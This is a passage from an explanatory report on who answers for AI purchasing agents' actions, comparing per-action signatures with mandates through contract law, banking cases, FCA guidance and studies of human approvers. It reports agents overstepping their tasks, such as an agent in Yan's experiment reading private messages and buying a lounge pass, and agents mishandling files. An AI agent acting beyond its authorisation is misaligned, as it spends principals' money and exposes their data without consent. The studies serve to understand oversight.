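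That price came from software used by B2C2, a trading firm. The software normally calculated its prices from other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for times when there were too few offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

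B2C2 won by four judges to one. The majority held that the programs had made valid contracts, even though neither side knew of the contracts or their terms beforehand. It rejected Quoine's argument that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. In the majority's view, they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances. A mistake undoes a contract only if it concerns one of the terms and, under the ordinary common-law rule, the other party knows of it.

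The judges still had to decide whose knowledge counted, since no person at B2C2 took part in the trades. Boonen's program was deterministic and did only what he had programmed it to do, so they concluded that the programmer's knowledge counted. They considered the whole period from the writing of the program to the making of the contract, so that someone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it can't plead ignorance. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and didn't know about the fault at Quoine. B2C2 was therefore entitled to hold the buyers to the trades.

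Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He thought the court should ask how a person who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades, and that such a person would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The case is discouraging for a company that wants to get out of the order for the trays. The majority relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. The trainer had to take the oats even if the seller knew of his mistake, unless their age was part of the bargain. By the same reasoning, a supplier who knows that the food company has dropped the product may apparently stay silent and sell it the trays, as long as the supplier doesn't lie.

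Agency law could give a different result if the company had turned its unstated assumption into a limit the supplier knew about. Suppose the company has sent the supplier a mandate that covers only "packaging for products we currently make", and the supplier has heard that the product is discontinued. The supplier then has reason to think that the agent lacks authority to order the trays, and the company has a fair argument for refusing them. That argument fails if the supplier hadn't heard about the discontinuation.

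The majority also pointed out that the traders could have bargained for a right to review or cancel the trades, but hadn't. The food company can negotiate a supply agreement that lets it cancel any order from the agent within 24 hours, which would give a purchasing supervisor time to catch the tray order in the afternoon review. Suppliers of custom goods may charge for this right or refuse it.

### Whose knowledge counts under a mandate

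The *Quoine* rule is harder to apply to a finance director and her mandate than to a programmer and his program. Like Boonen, the programmer in *Quoine*, she sets the limits in advance, doesn't see the individual contracts, and can stop the agent if she learns that something is wrong. But Boonen's program determined the price of every offer, whereas her mandate only rules some orders out. The language model chooses among the rest and may choose differently on another day, so a court can't infer her intention from an order. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

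Suppose a supplier mistakenly lists trays at €0.08 each instead of €0.80, and the agent orders 12,000 for €960 instead of €9,600. To escape the contract at common law, the supplier has to prove that the food company knew about the mistake. The vendor's engineers know nothing about trays, and the finance director hasn't seen the order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when nobody was involved at the time. If only the finance director's counts, the company keeps a bargain that a human buyer with the same information as the agent might have lost.

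Part of the majority's reasoning applies well here. If she had told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy quickly, she would be like a programmer who designs software to exploit mistakes. If she learned of the misprint before the agent placed the order, and left the agent running for that reason, her later knowledge would also count against the company.

The majority's test is hard to apply if the agent's own log says "this price is probably a misprint" a second before the order. Boonen's software produced no such record, so the majority had no reason to consider one. A court could treat the log as the company's knowledge, on the ground that the company should not gain by leaving it to software to notice errors. It could also hold that only people can know things. Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what a person would have concluded from the circumstances.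 It looks better suited to agents of this kind, though it was the minority view and makes contracts less certain.

### What the bank may take at face value

The company's bank is another outsider that must decide whether to trust a signature. In *Philipp*, criminals tricked a couple out of most of their life savings.

In 2018, a caller who claimed to work for the regulator deceived Fiona Philipp into telling Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. When she sued, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a valid instruction from its customer, and that it is not for the bank to judge whether the payment is wise.

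The position is different when an agent gives the instruction for the customer. The judges explained this with the case of Sir Harold Reckitt, who gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, a power of attorney and told his bank that it applied "without restriction". Lord Terrington used it to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held in 1929 that he had no authority to do so, because people who appoint an agent don't authorise the agent to steal from them. If the circumstances would make a reasonable banker suspect the agent of dishonesty, the bank has to check with the customer before it pays. If it pays without checking, it can't charge the customer's account.

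This rule may give the mandate an advantage. Suppose an intruder's false invoices lead to 40 payments of €10,000 to a single account within five minutes. If the finance director had been tricked into signing all 40, the bank would have valid instructions from an honest person with authority, and would have to pay. If the agent signs them, the bank is relying on authority the company has delegated, and might have to make inquiries before paying because of the payments' speed and pattern. But the rule was made for dishonest people, and no English court has yet had to decide whether it covers hijacked software.

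Even if it does, the protection is modest. *Tacking fraud* (2026) explains that the bank's duty arises only when it knows of circumstances that call for an inquiry, and that it has no general duty to look for them. Forty payments in five minutes might call for an inquiry, but one €9,600 payment to a regular supplier would not. The court accepted that a bank and its customer can agree that the bank will refuse suspicious instructions, so a written agreement is safer than relying on the bank to become suspicious.

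### Reasonable steps

The finance director is personally liable for little of this. Someone who signs for a company within her powers commits the company, not herself. The exception is that someone who claims authority she doesn't have must compensate outsiders for losses they suffer by relying on it. This could apply to the finance director if the board never settled whether her €50,000 limit applies to each payment or to a whole mandate worth over €5 million. But a supplier who can hold the company to the order through apparent authority has usually lost nothing by trusting her.

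She is more exposed to her employer, the shareholders and any regulator. The most developed rules on this are in the UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms. It assigns each regulated activity to a named individual, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) describes. To penalise a manager under this duty, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

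Senior managers must also delegate only to an appropriate person and supervise the work effectively. An AI agent isn't a person, so on a strict reading a manager can't delegate to it and remains responsible for both the task and the tool she uses to do it.

Regulators can penalise a manager for weak supervision, as a case from before AI agents shows. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's troubled move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. A finance director who signs a mandate because the vendor says the limits work is in a similar position.

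The food company isn't a financial firm, so the regime doesn't apply to it. But directors in most countries owe their company a duty of care, and a court applying that duty will ask similar questions. Blycha and colleagues argue that harm from agents is now foreseeable, because agents have exceeded their instructions in several published incidents. The legal test is generally whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. So the finance director can't defend herself by saying nobody could have predicted an order for these particular trays. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They also propose a legal and technical system that would provide both, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

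### What regulators said in 2026

The FCA has been clearer about who answers for an agent than about what that person has to do. In July 2026 it published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail financial services. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change the accountability model of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and the review reached the same conclusion. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* likewise promises firms more flexibility while keeping strong accountability.

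*Mills Review findings*, by the software vendor Aveni, reports that the review found the regime works well while people act as operators of AI, collaborators with it or consultants to it. Difficulties appear once people only approve or observe what the AI does, because meaningful human control becomes hard to demonstrate. A finance director seems to be an approver if she signs every payment and an observer if she signs a mandate, so the difficulties the review found apply to both options.

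The law firm CMS's *The Mills Review* says it is still unclear what counts as "reasonable steps" in that range. Freshfields notes that a committee of Parliament had already asked the FCA for practical guidance on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

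The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA also reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

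For now, the most useful practical advice comes from lawyers. HSF Kramer reads the Mills Review as asking firms to monitor results continuously, watch for drift and outliers, and be able to show how senior managers took reasonable steps. On that reading, a finance director who tests the limits only on the day she signs has done just part of what the review asks.

### Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires senior officers to sign for a company's system of internal controls. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with US-listed shares must certify its periodic financial reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls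 and state that they designed them or supervised their design. Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a report that doesn't comply, and up to $5 million and 20 years for doing so wilfully.

The officers don't vouch for each payment, so the certificate is more like a mandate than a signature on each action. But under the rules, internal control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". If the food company's shares were listed in New York, the finance director's mandate would be one of those authorisations, and the check on its constraints would be one of the controls she certifies.

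Even a foolish order raises no problem under that definition if it is within the mandate. The company spent €9,600 as management had authorised, and its accounts are accurate once it writes off the trays. The €14,000 payment is more serious, even if the goods are useful. The amount is trivial in the accounts of a company that spends €5 million a month through the agent, but the same fault might have let through €1.4 million. Auditors judge a weak control by the misstatement it could allow, so she may still have to report an error that has cost nothing to them and to the board's audit committee.

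A certificate that is based on the senior signatory's knowledge also gives her a reason to find out how the check works. Knight Capital's certificate showed that an officer can sign in good faith for controls that nobody has properly examined.

### The trays and the €14,000 order

The table assumes that the supplier acted honestly and knew nothing about the dropped product.

| Order | Signature | Does it bind the company? | What the finance director has to explain |
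|---|---|---|---|
| €9,600 of useless trays | Per-action | Yes. She approved it with actual authority. | Why she approved trays for a product the company had dropped |
| | Mandate | Yes, if the mandate mentions only suppliers and amounts. Probably yes if it has a purpose clause, because the supplier had no reason for doubt. | Whether the limits were sensible, and who had to tell the agent about dropped products |
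| €14,000 against a limit of €10,000 | Per-action | Yes. The amount is within her own €50,000 limit. | Only whether the purchase was sensible |
| | Mandate | Probably yes if the supplier never saw the limit, and probably no if it did, unless the company ratifies the order. | Why no program refused the order, and when anyone last tested the check |

If she signs for each action, her responsibility for the trays depends on what she knew and what the screen showed her. If she was in Tuesday's meeting, she will struggle to explain her approval on Wednesday. If nobody had told her and the screen showed an ordinary order from a regular supplier, a fair employer would look at how the news was passed on. She can't excuse herself by saying she left the details to others. In 2011 an Australian court rejected that defence from directors of the Centro property group, who had approved accounts that listed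 large short-term debts as long-term. They had relied on staff and auditors, but the court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error.

Under the mandate, the planning manager may carry most of the blame if his job was to update the production list and he was a week late. But the finance director is still responsible for acting on what she learns after she signs. If she heard on Tuesday that the company had dropped the product, knew that the agent reordered packaging automatically and told nobody, her position is little better than if she had signed Wednesday's order herself.

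For the €14,000 order, her best defence is a record that she saw the program reject a payment of €10,001, and that someone repeated the test after each software update. If the vendor introduced the fault overnight, she took reasonable steps and the company can claim against the vendor. If nobody ever tested the limit, the usefulness of the goods won't help her. She may still ratify the order the next morning, but she then answers for the purchase as well as the failed check.

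## Whether people who sign every action really check it

Signing all 60 payments protects the food company only if the finance director notices the wrong ones. So far, this report has used invented figures, between 10% and 40%, for the share of wrong payments she catches. The best real figures come from software development, where people already approve agents' actions one at a time, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

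Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission before many of its actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%, which Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took as an admission that the human check was not working. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

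People use automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which is closer to supervising a mandate than to neglect.

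A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking. If one payment in 200 is wrong, a finance director who judged every payment correctly would approve 99.5% of them, a higher rate than Claude Code's users have. A director who never looked would approve 100%, and nobody could reliably tell the two apart from a month's approval rate.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, though, and better code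 could also explain the fewer comments. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but had no direct measure of the code's quality.

A second study of code reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found habituation in their behavior, but no matching decline in the language of their comments. Their approval rate rose steadily. If the finance director's attention faded in the same way, nobody might notice the loss on any particular day.

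*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

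### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure attention properly by planting errors and counting how many people catch. Three experiments from 2026 did this with agents.

| Experiment | People checking | Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | One clearly dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people with at least basic programming skills | Faulty code that passed the checks provided | 39% (28 of 71) |
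| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people from outside the software industry | Seven actions beyond the assigned task, among 18 | 60% (142 of 238) |

Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a dangerous command, and 143 of the 1,053 testers (about 14%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

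The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than the finance director would. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The check's success may not carry over to purchasing, because a dangerous command can be recognised from its text, but you can't tell from the order for packaging trays that the company has dropped the product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

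Dissanayake and colleagues gave people more time and a clearer responsibility for the result. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks, and in two of them the agent produced code with a hidden defect. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They still missed most of the defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would therefore learn little by asking its finance director whether she was sure about an action she had signed. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these are small groups. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference.

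Yan's participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The agent attempted some excessive actions, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved each action separately let 40% of the excessive actions through. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, which cost them no real money, so their approvals are weaker evidence of inattention than missing a dangerous command would be.

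Another group in the same experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the people who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Yan added some of these participants later without random assignment, but the result was much the same without them. Mandates that rely on step-ups, which send an action back to a person for approval, may therefore fail to stop excessive actions because the person approves them.

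At one error in 200, the food company's agent would make about 78 wrong payments in a year of 260 working days. At the catch rates in the table, the finance director would stop between 11 and 47 of them. Even at the highest rate, 31 wrong payments would go out with her signature. None of the experiments involved invoices, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Robo-signing

Long before AI agents, American mortgage companies showed that people may sign a document without doing the check their signature is supposed to certify. In 23 states and jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually filed an affidavit, a sworn written statement of what the borrower owed. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents without a trial, so they relied heavily on the signer having checked the account.

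Many people who signed foreclosure affidavits for large US mortgage companies had not checked them. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General, examined the five largest companies that handled government-insured mortgages. A team leader at one of them, Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. In the affidavits he stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts, but he signed without seeing the supporting documents. Signers at Wells Fargo signed hundreds a day, and most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Some had the title of vice president but no duties except signing.

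As a second check, a notary was supposed to watch each person sign and confirm who they were. HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that the team leader at Ally delivered his signed affidavits in a batch, and that a notary commonly stamped them the next day. Notaries at Wells Fargo admitted stamping documents that nobody had signed yet. A company that requires two signatures on every payment should not assume that the second person will catch what the first missed.

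Ally's mortgage business, then known as GMAC, apologised but called the fault procedural. National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* reported that the company believed the facts in the affidavits were accurate, and that the problems lay in the notarisation and the claims of personal knowledge. A document can be correct even if nobody has read it, but that defence looked weak at JPMorgan Chase. The inspector general reviewed 36 cases there and found documentation of the debt in only four, three of which had the wrong amount, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*.

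In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, most of it in relief for borrowers. The court orders required signers to review reliable evidence of the debt and the default before swearing to them, as signers had already claimed to do in their affidavits. The orders also required training and an independent monitor to check that the companies complied.

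The finance director's 60 payments a day are far fewer than 400 affidavits. But the signers at Ally and Wells Fargo, and the lawyers who signed filings citing invented cases, all swore to what they signed without reading it. The volume of work and their employers' expectations influenced them more than the wording above the signature.

### The Bybit theft

Reading each transaction carefully doesn't protect signers if the screen shows them false details. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit required several authorised people to approve transfers from the wallet, but the thieves had tampered with the web interface the signers used to view transactions. It showed what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, while the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control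 of the wallet.

Every signature was genuine and came from an authorized person. Having several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same compromised interface. They could have discovered the fraud only by checking the transaction's contents another way, such as with a separate device that decoded the transaction into readable terms.

AP2's trusted surface is meant to address this danger by keeping the language model away from the screen. But Bybit's interface was ordinary software, so removing the model is not enough. For large payments, the food company could have the bank's own app display the amount and account number a second time, so an intruder would have to compromise two unrelated systems.

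### Whether signing changes the signer

People may check a document more carefully when they have to sign it in their own name. The best evidence comes from auditing. From 2009, the partner in charge of a British company's audit had to sign the report personally; before that, the firm's name was enough. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) compared audits from before and after the change. Afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits, and auditors were more willing to qualify their reports. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work, or at least charged for the added risk.

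Later research has been less encouraging. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar requirement in the Netherlands and found no evidence that audits improved. When the United States began requiring firms to name the partner in a public filing, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared the affected audits with several control groups and found little evidence that quality improved. However, naming a partner in a filing is a weaker requirement than signing the report, and the British change coincided with the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. The effect of a personal signature therefore remains uncertain. These studies also concern a single signature after weeks of work, so they are weak evidence about whether someone approving forty payments in an afternoon checks each one.

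In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and a field study of car insurance customers, and several government agencies changed their forms as a result. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published six new experiments with nearly 5,800 participants and found no effect. The following year the bloggers at Data Colada, who investigate doubtful research, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original paper. Because the failed claim was about where to sign, its failure doesn't show that signing itself has no effect, but a company has no good reason to expect people to check more carefully if it moves the signature box.

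### Blame without control

If a signature does little to make people check, its main effect may be to determine who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

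A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 both supports the idea and shows its limits. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had criticised Uber for failing to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. But they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, so she was partly at fault too.

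The finance director is in a stronger position than the driver was, because she has the authority to refuse an arrangement that gives her only ten seconds to check each payment. If she accepts it without protest, she fairly bears some of the blame. A junior clerk she hands the job to has no such choice. Before holding a signer responsible, a company should ask whether the signer had the time and information to find the error, and could have refused to sign without suffering for it.

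European data protection law also distinguishes real human review from token approval, though for a different purpose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve each decision as a token gesture. The employee must exercise meaningful oversight and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

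In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human involvement in several of them was little more than symbolic. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

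These rules protect individuals, so they would not usually apply to the tray order. They would apply if the food company used an agent to reject job applicants and a manager approved 200 rejections in ten minutes without opening a file. The law would probably treat those decisions as automated despite the manager's approval. The rules on bank transfers are far less demanding, since the finance director's signature binds the company whether or not she read what she signed.

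### What might raise the catch rate

Supporters of human approval can reply that these failures come from badly designed approval. They can add that people are still needed because testing an agent before use cannot cover everything it might do, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues. A company could send its signers fewer requests, show them clearer screens, test them with planted errors and give them time to read. The evidence for these remedies varies widely.

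The case for fewer requests rests mainly on the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers as their sessions went on. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to engage with larger and rarer decisions. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, without having found an error in it. In Yan's experiment, fewer requests did not improve checking. A third group received ten requests, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who received all 18 requests. Shortening an already short list may make no difference. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming an agent's work at selected points during a task to confirming it only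 at the end, but a preference is weak evidence about catching errors. The formula for deciding which payments merit a signature therefore needs catch rates that the company has measured itself.

Clearer displays address a proven cause of failure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 31, the request showed the user a command but not its effect on their files. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. There is less proof that a better display solves the problem. When Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google redesigned the Chrome browser's security warning in 2015, nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, but the redesign failed in its aim of making people understand the warning. Steering people towards "no" works when "no" is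 nearly always right, as it is for a dangerous website, but would do harm on a payment screen where 199 requests in 200 are good. The finance director needs facts that distinguish the bad request, such as a line from the production list showing that the company dropped this product on Tuesday.

Planted errors have the best evidence behind them, though most of it comes from outside finance. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. Airports already use a version of this method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

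The results with agents are consistent with this but less certain. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the second, although practice alone may explain some of the gain. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 95% of participants told an agent it could always share at least one kind of data, but many reconsidered their permissions once they saw it make mistakes. The effect may fade quickly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when there had been one correct task since the failure. The second figure comes from just six people, too few to set a precise schedule, but it suggests that one exercise a year would do little.

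Suppose the finance director signs the ten riskiest payments each day and the company adds one false invoice a week. She would then see an error more than once a week, instead of seeing only a real one about once a month. The signing program must block payment of the false invoice even if she approves it. After a year she would have faced about 50 tests. If she caught 20, her catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that her rate isn't as low as 10%, but not to distinguish 40% from 50%.

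It is harder to prove that more time helps. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of that difference is the time it took to fix the defect. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, which fits with stopping to read and think. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) provides firmer evidence. Some participants had to wait for an AI's suggestion or make their own decision before seeing it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and explanation at once, but they rated these designs worst. A company that introduces such delays should expect complaints and requests to switch them off.

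## Whether a mandate captures what its signer wanted

People who approve every payment miss many of the wrong ones, which makes a mandate more attractive. But a mandate works well only if the finance director can express what she wants as constraints and the agent chooses sensibly among the purchases those constraints permit.

### Which wishes become constraints

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines ten types of constraint. The checkout mandate can list the permitted merchants and the permitted items. The payment mandate can limit the payee, the means of payment, the firm that starts the payment, the amount, the total budget, and the frequency and dates of payments. The tenth type ties a payment mandate to its checkout mandate.

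Only the item list concerns the goods themselves. A program matches items by product code, and the quantities must match exactly. In AP2's example, a shopper allows one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for both the red and the blue shoes fails, and so does an order without the socks. The finance director could permit either of two trays in the same way, but she could not ask for "about 12,000, or more if there's a good discount".

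A new type of constraint in AP2 needs a name, a set of data fields and an algorithm that evaluates it. So a signer's wish can become a constraint only if somebody can write that algorithm and the program that runs it has the necessary facts. "Suitable quality" is hard to define, and often nobody can judge it until the goods arrive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a marketplace with this problem. Buying agents see the price and the advertised quality, but learn the true quality only after they have paid. They can also check the seller's ratings and, in one version of the market, whether the product has a warranty. A company can write indirect signs of quality like these into a mandate, though a well-rated seller can still deliver bad trays.

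The table matches some of the finance director's wishes with the constraint closest to each. The first four constraints use AP2's standard types, and the fifth depends on the company's own signing program.

| What she wants | Nearest constraint | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A fair price | Maximum amount per payment | €9,600 for trays worth €6,000 |
| Reliable suppliers | List of permitted suppliers | An order from a supplier that has started delivering late |
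| Delivery by Friday | Range of payment dates | Payment on Wednesday for delivery in three weeks |
| Trays that suit the product | List of product codes | The same code after the supplier has changed the plastic |
| Only what the company needs | Current production list | Trays for a current product that already has a year's stock |
| A higher price only when it is worth paying | None | Any choice within the other limits |

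Verifiable Intent has the same gap, since no program enforces what its mandates say about the product.

The last row is the hardest to fix. A constraint separates permitted orders from forbidden ones, but it doesn't rank the permitted ones. Suppose one permitted tray costs 8% more than another and arrives two days earlier. Whether the earlier delivery is worth the money depends on that week's stocks and production, and the agent has to guess what the finance director would prefer.

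### The family holiday

In the holiday Wagman imagines, the parents had authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip was nothing like what the family had asked for. An AP2 mandate with a $5,000 budget and a list of travel companies would not have prevented any of the three mistakes. AP2's date constraint would not have stopped the agent from booking flights for the wrong weekend, because it covers the date of payment, not travel.

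The parents could have defined their own constraints for the travel dates, the journey time to the beach and the number of checked bags. A program could easily test all of these if the airline and the hotel supplied the data in a standard form. The constraints could therefore have prevented the mistakes, but only if the parents had thought of them beforehand. Most parents would think of the dates and some would think of the beach, but very few would anticipate an airline's software offering to remove their bags.

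The parents' trade-offs are harder to write down. If flights on the right weekend cost $700 more, they might accept a plainer hotel, stay one night fewer or go $100 over budget, and they may not know which until they see the options. Wagman wants the merchant's agent, the payment provider and any later arbiter to be able to verify the constraints that matter without exposing the user's private instructions. That looks feasible for "two checked bags" but much less so for "we would rather be near the beach than have a nice room". An agent could take that preference into account, but no program could reliably check it.

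### Tight limits and loose ones

A company that can't foresee every mistake might tighten its limits. Suppose the food company lowers its limit from €10,000 to €5,000 per payment, and about 15 of the 60 daily payments, averaging €7,500, exceed the new limit. If one in 200 of these payments is wrong and the company would lose the whole amount, refusing all 15 prevents an average loss of about €560 a day but also blocks nearly 15 good orders. The lower limit saves money only if blocking a good order costs less than about €38, which is unlikely when the factory needs the flour on Monday.

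A check against the production list is more selective. Suppose it stops half of the wrong orders and only one in 100 of the good ones, perhaps because the planning manager hasn't yet added a new product to the list. With an average payment of €4,000, the check is worthwhile as long as blocking a good order costs less than about €1,000.

These figures are invented, but the reason they differ applies generally. The amount of an order is a poor guide to whether the company wanted it, so a limit on amounts must block many good orders to stop one bad one. The company will usually gain more by finding a constraint that better matches what it wants than by lowering the limit. Before the finance director signs, her staff can test the draft mandate on last month's 1,300 payments and count the good orders it would have refused and the known mistakes it would have allowed.

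Sending blocked orders back to her as step-ups makes a mistaken refusal cheaper, but it also gives her more orders to check.

### Experiments with buying agents

An agent may not follow a customer's wishes well even when they are clear. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The right choice didn't depend on taste, because the buying agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

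An order that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The score was that value minus the price paid. If a meal usually costs $11, the right meal at $10 scores 12, while an $8 meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −8. A mandate that listed only restaurants and amounts would have permitted both orders.

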